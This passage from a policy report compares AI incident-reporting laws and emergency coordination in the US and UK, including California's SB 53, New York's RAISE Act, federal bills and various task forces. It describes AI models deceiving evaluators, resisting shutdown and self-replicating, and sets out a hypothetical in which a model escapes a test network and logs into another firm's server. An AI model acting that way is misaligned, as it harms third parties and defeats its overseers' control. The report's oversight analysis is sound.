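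CLTR recommended that the government take three immediate steps. The first was to set up a system for reporting incidents in its own use of AI, perhaps by extending the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithms. The second was to ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were. The third was for DSIT to build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database.

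None of these three steps would have required companies to report anything, so a minister could have carried out all of them and still not learned of an accident at a frontier developer. CLTR presented them as a starting point, and the database could eventually have included reports from all UK regulators.

### The parts of a reporting duty

A law that requires companies to report incidents must specify who reports, what counts as an incident, who receives the report, the deadline, who else may see the report, and what happens if a company doesn't report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats many of these as design choices, with different options suiting different circumstances.

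The most important part of a reporting requirement is its definition of an incident. Officials will get too many trivial reports if the definition is too loose, but will hear nothing until the emergency has begun if it requires serious injury. Reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are valuable because near misses can expose the same weaknesses as accidents without the casualties.

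Companies have a reason to tell a regulator as little as possible, because it can act on what they report. An agency without regulatory powers may get franker reports, but it then has to persuade somebody else to act. Publishing a report could help an attacker if it describes a weakness that nobody has fixed, but other developers cannot learn from a report that only the agency sees.

The length of a reporting deadline can be misleading on its own, because the event it runs from matters as much. A company that must report within three days of reasonably suspecting an incident has less room to delay than one that has three days from confirming it.

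American researchers argued for such a system before CLTR did. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2024) wrote that the US had no concerted policy effort to document AI incidents and learn from them. California enacted an AI incident reporting law eighteen months later.

### California's SB 53

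Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. It succeeded SB 1047, a stronger bill that he had vetoed the year before. After that veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, whose June 2025 report recommended incident reporting, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*. The law's opening findings credit the group with "sound principles", which is direct evidence of influence by a panel the governor appointed, not by a think tank.

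The reporting duty applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Biden's order used the same threshold, but California also counts later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

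A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

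A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

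Of SB 53's reporting clauses, only the one on deception covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. The developer in Wasil and colleagues' second scenario would therefore not have to report the theft of its model's weights until somebody was hurt, and by then the weights might have been abroad for months.

A developer ordinarily has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Ordinary reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. They need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Members of the public can also file reports.

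The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the office may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. Starting January 1, 2027, the office must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. If a large developer fails to report, the state attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the law sets no fine for them.

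Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months by default. This is more monitoring than incident reporting. It partly fills a gap in the federal scheme of June 2026, which does not apply to models that a company never plans to release. However, the developer writes the summary and can propose a different schedule.

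Amendments in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The final law requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after

New York's legislature passed a tougher law in 2025, but amendments removed most of the difference before it could take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The table compares the version the legislature first passed, from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), with the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

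| | As first passed | As amended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | All frontier developers, defined as in California |
| What counts | Known critical harm, or an event that gives "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of it | California's definition |
| Ordinary deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours |
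| Recipient | Attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |

The change to the definition is the largest loss for emergency preparedness. The original text would have required developers to report certain events that showed a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. These events were stolen or escaped weights, a critical failure of technical controls, unauthorised use, and a model acting on its own without a user's request.

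Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection is partly valid, because models that work as agents constantly do things no user specifically asked for, and a developer would have had to decide which of them were evidence of danger. But the replacement definition has the same problem, since "materially increased catastrophic risk" is no easier to measure. Requiring an injury makes the definition more specific, but only because it excludes most of the events that give advance warning.

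New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that used much of the California text but kept several of New York's provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). These included the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15-day deadline starts when the incident is discovered. A New York developer therefore cannot delay its report by investigating until it is certain.

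A few of the amendments made the law broader. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to just over 50. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also notes that the original would have excluded some harm by third parties unless it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and that the final version dropped this test. The new office can also make rules, and the amended text specifically lets it consider further reporting requirements, including on what companies share after an incident. The office could use such rules to restore some of what other amendments removed, without another vote in the legislature.

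The California and New York laws both let the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own. New York still requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. California has no such requirement, so its emergency office could have to rely on the federal government to pass reports on. Both laws could also lose force if Congress overrode state AI rules.

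New York's experience only partly supports the common view that narrow measures do well. The reporting duty was narrow and survived, but with a much tighter definition of an incident and a tenth of the original fine. The ban on unreasonably risky releases was dropped. It was at least partly broad by the four questions set out earlier, because although it covered few firms, it depended on a judgement about risk and could keep a model off the market.

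### Protection for employees who report

A reporting duty depends on the company recognising an incident and admitting to it. Employees are a second source of information, and Somani and colleagues at RAND recommended in July 2025 that governments give them safe channels for disclosure. The demand was already familiar in California, where the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of SB 1047 had quoted *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024 by a group of current and former OpenAI employees. Senator Scott Wiener put whistleblower protections into SB 53 early in 2025, months before RAND's report, so they cannot have come from RAND's recommendation.

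Under the final law, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists. Contracts cannot forbid such disclosures. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

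Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and show the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses a director, that director is not shown the disclosure.

The main limit on these protections is that they apply only to covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations and so is less help when the company has broken no rule. The protections for covered employees do extend to some events that the company itself need not report, because the definition of a critical safety incident that applies to employees includes a theft of model weights that causes only property damage.

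New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protections. An early draft, printed by the State Senate, protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers, and set penalties of up to $10,000 for each employee a company retaliated against. The legislature removed these protections, along with compulsory outside audits, before it passed the bill, so they were already gone when the governor amended it.

In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would protect AI whistleblowers, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A separate bipartisan bill, pending in November 2025, would also protect them.

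### The federal bills

The two main reporting bills in Congress would make companies report much more than the states require. Rep. Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on June 25. He called it an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. That description is fair because the bill covers dangerous abilities as well as dangerous events.

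Developers would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about a model that tried to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. They would also have to report thefts of model weights, credible attempts at theft, and model abilities that could seriously advance cyberattacks or the making of biological, chemical, nuclear or other weapons. These requirements would apply even if no one had been injured. They would largely close the gap that Wasil and colleagues found in how Biden's order covered dangers noticed outside formal tests.

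The clause on AI research covers a model that has shown it can speed up or automate AI development "when unprompted". It may not cover Wasil and colleagues' first scenario, in which the company sets its model to work on AI research, because a lawyer could argue that a model following instructions is not unprompted.

The bill explicitly covers near misses. A developer must report when one of the listed incidents was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but was averted only by something other than the developer's safeguards, such as luck or an incompetent attacker. Companies therefore do not have to report every attack their safeguards block, but the reports will not show how often an attack was stopped only by the last safeguard.

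Moran's bill would also protect companies that report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Agencies could still use the information to respond to a threat, and the developer would remain liable for anything that others proved independently. Companies would probably write more candidly under these terms. But an agency that learned from a report that a developer's safeguards were poor could not base a new requirement on that information unless it could present the requirement as preventing a risk to national security or public safety.

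A company that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million, with each day counting as a separate offence. The bill would give the Secretary 180 days to define which models and developers it covers. If a report showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have to inform congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours.

The FRONTIER Act is a broader bill on audits, transparency and emergency orders. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 as one part of their Great American AI Act draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The reporting section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows California's, but it counts unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control as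 critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt. Developers would have to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it had occurred, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. Fines would reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, and would also apply to smaller frontier developers.

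In November the sponsors updated the bill. The new version adds civil penalties for near misses and wider reporting on model deception and critical infrastructure, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for corporate risk officers. It is unclear from that description whether a company would be penalised for having a near miss or for failing to report one. Penalties for failing to report encourage reporting, while penalties for the near miss itself give companies a reason not to look for one. In American aviation, by contrast, a pilot who promptly files a confidential report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation.

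Neither bill has much time left, because this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to start again. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill was still not law on November 23. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would also require incident reporting, but its sponsors had released only an outline by then.

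### The United Kingdom

Two British laws require some companies to report data breaches or service disruptions, but neither requires a frontier developer to report an AI incident as such. Under data protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner about a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, such as energy, transport and water, to report serious disruptions. They also cover some digital services, including cloud computing.

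The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to update the 2018 regulations. As introduced, the bill would extend them to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. These organisations would have to send their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre a first warning within 24 hours and a full report within 72. The bill would also require them to report incidents that could have a significant impact but have not yet had one. This would cover some near misses, which California's law mostly does not.

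The bill has no category for frontier developers, though one could fall under it by running a large data centre in Britain, selling cloud services or becoming a designated supplier. The reporting duty would then concern the security of the networks and systems behind the regulated service. A developer that found its model could help someone make a pathogen, or had been deceiving its testers, would have to report under the bill only if a system had also been compromised.

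This leaves the first blind spot CLTR identified, incidents in highly capable models, largely unchanged since 2024. CLTR returned to the subject on September 25, 2025 with a report on Britain's preparedness for AI security incidents. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarised the report for the law firm Burges Salmon.

### If a model escapes and nobody is hurt

The differences between these regimes are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills on a closed network. The model finds a mistake in the network's settings, reaches the internet and logs in to another company's server with a guessed password. It changes nothing there and does not try to hide. An engineer notices the traffic the next morning and shuts the model down.

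| Regime | Must the developer report? | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | No | None |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Probably | 72 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | No | None |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Probably | 7 days |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (bill) | Probably | 72 hours |
| UK law and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not as an AI incident | None |

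In California and New York, the developer would have had to report this incident only if the model had deceived it, because nobody was hurt and no other clause could apply. If the model had deleted its logs to avoid detection, the developer would have had to consider whether that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer makes this judgement itself, and it has a strong incentive to decide that the risk was not greater.

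Under New York's original text, the developer would probably have had to report the escape as a critical failure of technical controls, although it could have argued that one guessed password was not evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties.

Moran's bill covers attempts to gain unauthorised access. It exempts behaviour that appears only because a test was designed to produce it, if the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate what it would do in production. The better reading is that this exemption does not apply here, because the test called for hacking inside the closed network and the model went outside it. The developer might still claim the exemption, since it was testing for hacking. The near-miss clause would add little here, because the developer's own monitoring ended the episode.

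The FRONTIER Act makes "loss of control" reportable but does not include it among its defined terms. A model that moves freely around another company's server overnight seems to qualify, but the developer could argue that it had not lost control because it shut the model down as soon as it checked.

In Britain, the server's owner might have to report the break-in if it ran a regulated service or the model had accessed personal data. The owner might not know that an AI system was responsible.

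### Scores

New York's law does not fit the scale exactly, because the governor has signed it but it is not yet in force. It counts as pending until January 1, 2027. The other dates show when laws in force took effect or, for everything else, the date of the latest evidence.

| Country | Measure | Score | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US (California) | Reporting duty in SB 53 | Binding in statute (January 2026) | Harmless events count only if the model deceived its developer; no fine for smaller developers |
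| US (California) | Whistleblower protections in SB 53 | Binding in statute (January 2026) | Covers only staff who handle the risk of critical incidents |
| US (New York) | Reporting duty in the RAISE Act | Pending (in force January 1, 2027) | Amendments narrowed the definition and cut the fines |
| US (New York) | AI whistleblower protections | No action | Removed from the bill before it passed |
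| US (federal) | AI Incident Reporting Act | Pending (June 2026) | Covers near misses that luck prevented; lapses on January 3, 2027 |
| US (federal) | FRONTIER Act, reporting section | Pending (November 2026) | Loss of control undefined; lapses on January 3, 2027 |
| US (federal) | AI whistleblower protections | Pending (November 2025) | The June 2026 draft also includes them |
| UK | Duty on developers to report AI incidents | No action (November 2025) | Data and network laws apply only incidentally |
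| UK | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Pending (November 2025) | Concerns the security of regulated services, not the behaviour of models |
| UK | CLTR's pilot incident database | No action | No government announcement of one is known |

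## Early warning and coordination between agencies

The incident-reporting laws in California and New York mostly apply after somebody has been hurt. Early warning should come sooner, when a model can do something dangerous but has not yet done it. For the think tanks' chain of detection, escalation and response to work at that stage, officials have to agree a threshold in advance, name an office to receive warnings and rehearse the agencies' response. Since 2024 the US government has announced a body or programme for most of these steps, but there is public evidence of work by only a few of them. Britain has a long-established emergency planning system, but there is no public sign that it covers loss of control of an AI model.

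### No agreed threshold

A 2025 RAND study of AI loss of control by Somani and colleagues found that detection depended mostly on developers' own tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with little checking by independent evaluators. By then, researchers had seen warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. Models with public weights are harder to monitor because anyone can modify them without being observed.

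Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a warning sign should trigger an emergency response, and the safety frameworks that developers had published took inconsistent approaches to escalation. If a model deceived its testers in one run out of a thousand, an official could reasonably file the result, ask for more tests or alert the national security adviser. Without a threshold, the choice would depend on who was on duty. Waiting for certainty is risky because containment may fail if the system has already gained significant control over resources.

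At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the European Union and 27 countries, including the UK and the US, agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit in February 2025, five months before RAND published its finding.

Existing official thresholds serve purposes other than triggering an emergency response. California's figure of 10^26 operations determines which developers must report incidents. Under the executive order of June 2026, the NSA's classified cyber benchmark determines which models the government would like to see early. The officials the NSA's director consults would hear about an alarming score, and the order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But the order does not set a score that would require anyone to start an emergency response, or specify who would run one.

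### The proposal for coordinated disclosure

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed a scheme for disclosing dual-use AI capabilities. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) adapts a practice from cybersecurity, in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and allows time for a fix, often 90 days, before publishing.

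In the IAPS version, a "finder", such as a developer or an outside tester, sends evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator inside the government. The coordinator sorts the reports and forwards the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the harm. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to name the coordinator, and either Congress or the president to choose lead agencies for the groups of defenders. Reporting could be compulsory, voluntary or a mixture of both.

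For example, a developer might find halfway through training that its model can break into a common type of hospital equipment. The coordinator would check the evidence, then tell health officials, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the manufacturer, which could fix the equipment before the model came out. The developer would need to know only one telephone number, which would ease the escalation problem that Wasil and colleagues described.

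The comparison with software has limits because a software maker can patch a flaw, but an AI developer may be unable to reliably remove a dangerous ability from a model, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Others therefore have to provide the defence, such as hospitals or companies that sell synthetic DNA. The scheme is least suited to loss of control. If a model is evading its own developer, few people outside the company can act until it reaches their computers. The most useful response might be to stop the model, but a coordinator could not order that.

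### The 2024 memorandum and the testing taskforce

President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, signed on October 24, 2024, made the AI Safety Institute at the Commerce Department the government's main contact with developers for testing. If the institute or another agency concluded that a model's capabilities could significantly harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer and pass on any recommendations. The memorandum also assigned classified testing to agencies with the relevant secrets, including the NSA for cyberattacks and the Energy Department for nuclear and radiological risks.

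Biden issued the memorandum with less than three months left in office. It gave the NSA 120 days, until late February 2025, to build its testing capability, and gave the institute 180 days to pursue early testing of at least two frontier models. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, under which officials had written the memorandum, but the revocation did not itself cancel the memorandum.

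Trump replaced the memorandum on June 5, 2026, three days after signing his order on frontier models. His new directive, which is mainly about the government's own use of AI, rescinds the Biden administration's policy, according to New Kerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026), and aims to get advanced AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies faster. It has four "pillars" (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) and gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the rules on autonomous weapons.

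The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to 15 officials, including the directors of national intelligence, the CIA and the FBI, but not the Secretary of Commerce. Biden had given the Commerce Department the leading role in the process, but by June 2026 the security agencies had a more prominent one. Commerce could still take part in the work, and its testing centre, CAISI, kept its agreements with developers.

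The other arrangement from Biden's last months was the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the Commerce Department announced on November 20, 2024. The AI Safety Institute chaired it, and the first members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop tests and carry out risk assessments and red-team exercises together, on subjects such as nuclear, biological and cyber threats. Working together made sense because the institute had access to unreleased models, which a nuclear laboratory might not, but lacked the laboratory's secret knowledge of which answers would be dangerous.

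The taskforce started work with named members. No joint assessment or exercise by it is publicly known, though much of its work would be secret. It was based on a department's announcement, not a statute or presidential order, so it could stop meeting without anyone revoking it.

### An information centre, and then a clearinghouse

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Department of Homeland Security to work with CAISI and the National Cyber Director to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The centre would share information about AI-related security threats across critical infrastructure. Banks and electricity companies have run similar centres for decades. Their members report attacks to the centre, which warns the other members, usually without revealing who was attacked.

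Under the plan, CISA was also to revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, so that security chiefs would consult their agency's chief AI officer and CAISI. NIST was to work with industry to include AI in the standards and equipment that incident response teams use.

Egan and colleagues at CNAS thought the plan was a solid start but called it a high-level blueprint. Many of its initiatives still needed money, legal authority and detailed rules. They also wanted AI companies to help CISA rewrite the playbooks and to have seats at the new centre, which would otherwise lack the firms most likely to see a danger first.

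Ten months later, Trump gave the Treasury a closely related task. His order of June 2, as printed in the Federal Register, required the department to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The order does not mention the centre that Homeland Security was supposed to build, and there is no clear public sign that the centre has opened.

The clearinghouse deals with software flaws, which AI models can now find faster than people can fix. Several companies may also waste time examining the same code or reporting the same flaw. The order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate the searches, confirm that the flaws are real and decide which patches matter most. Companies take part voluntarily. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including, where appropriate, access to frontier models. It provides no new money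 and makes the work subject to available funds.

The Congressional Research Service calculated that the first deadlines fell on July 2. The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, to help coordinate cyber defence across critical infrastructure, as CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) reported. Gold Eagle could not require companies to carry out the repairs it coordinated. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not named the agency that would run Gold Eagle from day to day or the participating infrastructure companies. The administration also had not explained how the programme would protect sensitive data or fit with CISA's existing programmes.

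A month later, CISA and the Treasury launched a reporting tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps to validate them, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts still considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. These accounts date from the summer and do not show how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped to fix.

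Like the IAPS scheme, Gold Eagle has a coordinator that receives reports, checks them and alerts people who can act. There is no evidence that officials took the idea from IAPS, and Gold Eagle handles a different kind of information. A developer whose model found 500 flaws in a week could report them all without telling Gold Eagle anything about the model. An official might guess from the number of reports that somebody had a powerful new system. But a model that could help design a pathogen, or that had tried to escape its developer's control, would not lead to such reports.

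### A real disclosure in December 2026

One case came much closer to what IAPS had described. On December 2, federal agencies revealed that AI firms had told them about "recent discoveries" in cryptography, according to a headline from The Record collected in *Cyber Security Headlines, Official Warnings and Threat Levels*. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and did not publish their methods or name the algorithms.

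After the finders told the US government about the discovery, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards. The US also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid, The Record reported. The government took both steps before the companies told the public.

This is good evidence that two leading developers will warn the government early about a cyber danger. It is weaker evidence that the official channels helped, since companies with contacts at the NSA could have done the same before those channels existed. The state reporting laws did not require the disclosure.

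The case may also have been unusually easy, because a major mathematical discovery reflects well on the company that makes it and concerns a weakness in other people's systems. A company that had lost control of its own model would be reporting a failure, possibly to an agency that could investigate it. Willingness to share a discovery is therefore weak evidence that a company would report a loss of control.

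### Who would lead the American response

RAND researchers used a simulation to test the last part of the chain. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack, and participants had to work out what it meant and recommend a response.

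Participants' recommendations depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. Those who suspected China wanted a very different response from those who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI, and the responses were incompatible. Many also thought existing capabilities were too weak, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as widely as in the scenario. They wanted faster technical analysis, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the crisis. The exercise cannot predict how real officials would behave, but it shows that a general promise to coordinate would not settle the hardest decision.

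In June 2024, CISA brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry at a Microsoft office in Virginia to practise responding to a cyber incident involving an AI system. It held a second exercise that September and used the lessons in a playbook for voluntary information sharing, published in January 2025. This work is among the best-documented coordination in either country. The exercises covered attacks involving AI systems, but not what to do if a developer lost control of its own model.

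In the defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee studies how AI may develop, including systems that might match human abilities in all areas, and what policies the department needs for adopting them and managing their risks. It has a firmer legal basis than any of the other arrangements described here, but it does long-range planning for a single department, so it would not run an emergency response. Outsiders have little evidence for judging its work until it reports to Congress, which it must do by January 31, 2027.

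The body with the most political weight is the AI task force that Trump announced in October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it has three vice chairs, according to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026). The president's chief science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also attended its December meeting with the companies. The task force has commissioned a risk report that will cover critical infrastructure and biosecurity as well as the control of models, Gold reported. The report's subject is therefore much wider than Gold Eagle's.

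The task force resembles the interagency working group that Egan and colleagues proposed in 2025, but they wanted the White House science office and the National Security Council to lead the group, and CAISI to be the government's lead agency on AI risks. An intelligence chief leads Trump's task force, which has 120 days to answer policy questions. It might become permanent, but it was not set up as a standing crisis team.

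CISA is missing from the White House's AI task force. The agency writes the federal response playbooks and works with the operators of power grids and water systems, but the White House has left it out of public discussions of the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' warnings that the group could therefore struggle to work with those operators. The agencies taking part also disagree with each other. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described the task force's job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Officials who disagree about policy can still cooperate in an emergency, but it is harder if they have not settled who is in charge.

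### Britain's risk registers

Britain already has a classified National Security Risk Assessment, which covers the most serious acute risks, those that might need an emergency response. Under the system described in the *Resilience Action Plan* (UK Government, 2025), each risk has a lead government department that must plan for it. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government, shares the leadership for risks that could affect the whole of society. The public version of the assessment is the National Risk Register, which had last been updated in January 2025 when the plan was published that July.

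The government reformed the system after COVID-19. It admits in the plan that the country was not as prepared for the pandemic as it should have been. Officials now update the assessment several times a year, and eight standing panels of outside experts challenge their conclusions. In principle, frequent updates suit AI well, since a register revised every few years would always be out of date.

But in the 2023 edition of the register, the government classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that does its damage gradually. According to the plan, the response to a chronic risk tends to come through changes in strategy or policy "rather than emergency civil contingency responses". A department can therefore take AI seriously as a chronic risk for years without writing an emergency plan for it.

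The plan also notes that a chronic risk can make an acute one more likely, as climate change does with floods. By the same reasoning, steady growth in AI abilities could lead to a sudden loss of control. The January 2025 register has no scenario for loss of control, but it covers cyberattacks and biological attacks, so departments have plans for some possible effects of an AI emergency. The classified assessment might contain an AI scenario, since the government publishes most of its contents but withholds a few very sensitive areas.

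If such an emergency happened, DSIT would be the obvious department to lead at first, because it is responsible for AI policy. It includes AISI, so a worrying test result could reach a minister quickly. It would become less clear who should lead as the effects spread. The energy department would get involved if there were a blackout, the health department if hospitals were disrupted, and the intelligence agencies if a foreign attack were suspected. The Cabinet Office could take charge, but there is no public AI scenario, so nobody outside government can tell when it would.

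The UK government takes an "all hazards" approach, building general tools that help in any crisis because it cannot predict how each one will unfold. Emergency messages to mobile phones, for example, work regardless of what cut off the electricity. These tools are a reasonable way to deal with the consequences of an AI emergency, and might make a specific AI plan unnecessary for that purpose. They do less to address the cause, because somebody would still have to find out which model was responsible, reach its developer (probably in the United States) and work out how to contain it.

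Exercises would expose these gaps. Britain has a National Exercising Programme, and in autumn 2025 the government ran Exercise Pegasus, a very large pandemic simulation it announced in advance. No comparable exercise with frontier AI companies is publicly known.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Some AI emergencies would involve another country from the start. Egan and colleagues recommended that the US discuss real-time incident response with other governments, including adversaries. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

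The RAND exercise suggests that if American officials could not tell whether an attack came from China or from a rogue AI, a quick message from Beijing with technical evidence might stop them from retaliating against the wrong party. A denial without evidence would do little to persuade them, because a government that had launched the attack would deny it too. China could also use such a channel to warn the US about a model that had escaped from a Chinese developer, though it would first have to admit the failure.

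Little is publicly known about how the channel operates, including which offices would answer, what kind of incident should prompt a call and whether anyone has tested it. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

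Older links between the US and China give some reason for caution, because one side is most likely to refuse a call when relations are at their worst, which is also when a channel is most useful. Their defence ministries have had a direct telephone line since 2008. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, the American defence secretary asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, but China declined.

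### Easy to announce and hard to verify

Coordination between agencies attracts little opposition. Reporting duties impose costs on companies, and powers to halt a model threaten their business, but a taskforce needs only a few officials to meet. A president can also create one without Congress. This probably helps explain why the US created so many taskforces under two administrations that disagreed about most of AI policy.

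Outsiders can't easily check how well agencies coordinate. If a state requires reports within 72 hours, a court can decide whether a company missed the deadline, but no similar test exists for whether two agencies would understand each other in an emergency. Governments also have good reasons to keep some of the evidence secret, since an honest account of an exercise would show an enemy where the response was weakest. The public can't easily tell whether a taskforce is working in secret or has stopped meeting.

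Even a real exercise is little evidence of preparedness if nobody acts on its findings. In 2016 the UK government rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe outbreak. The government had still not acted on many of the lessons when COVID-19 arrived.

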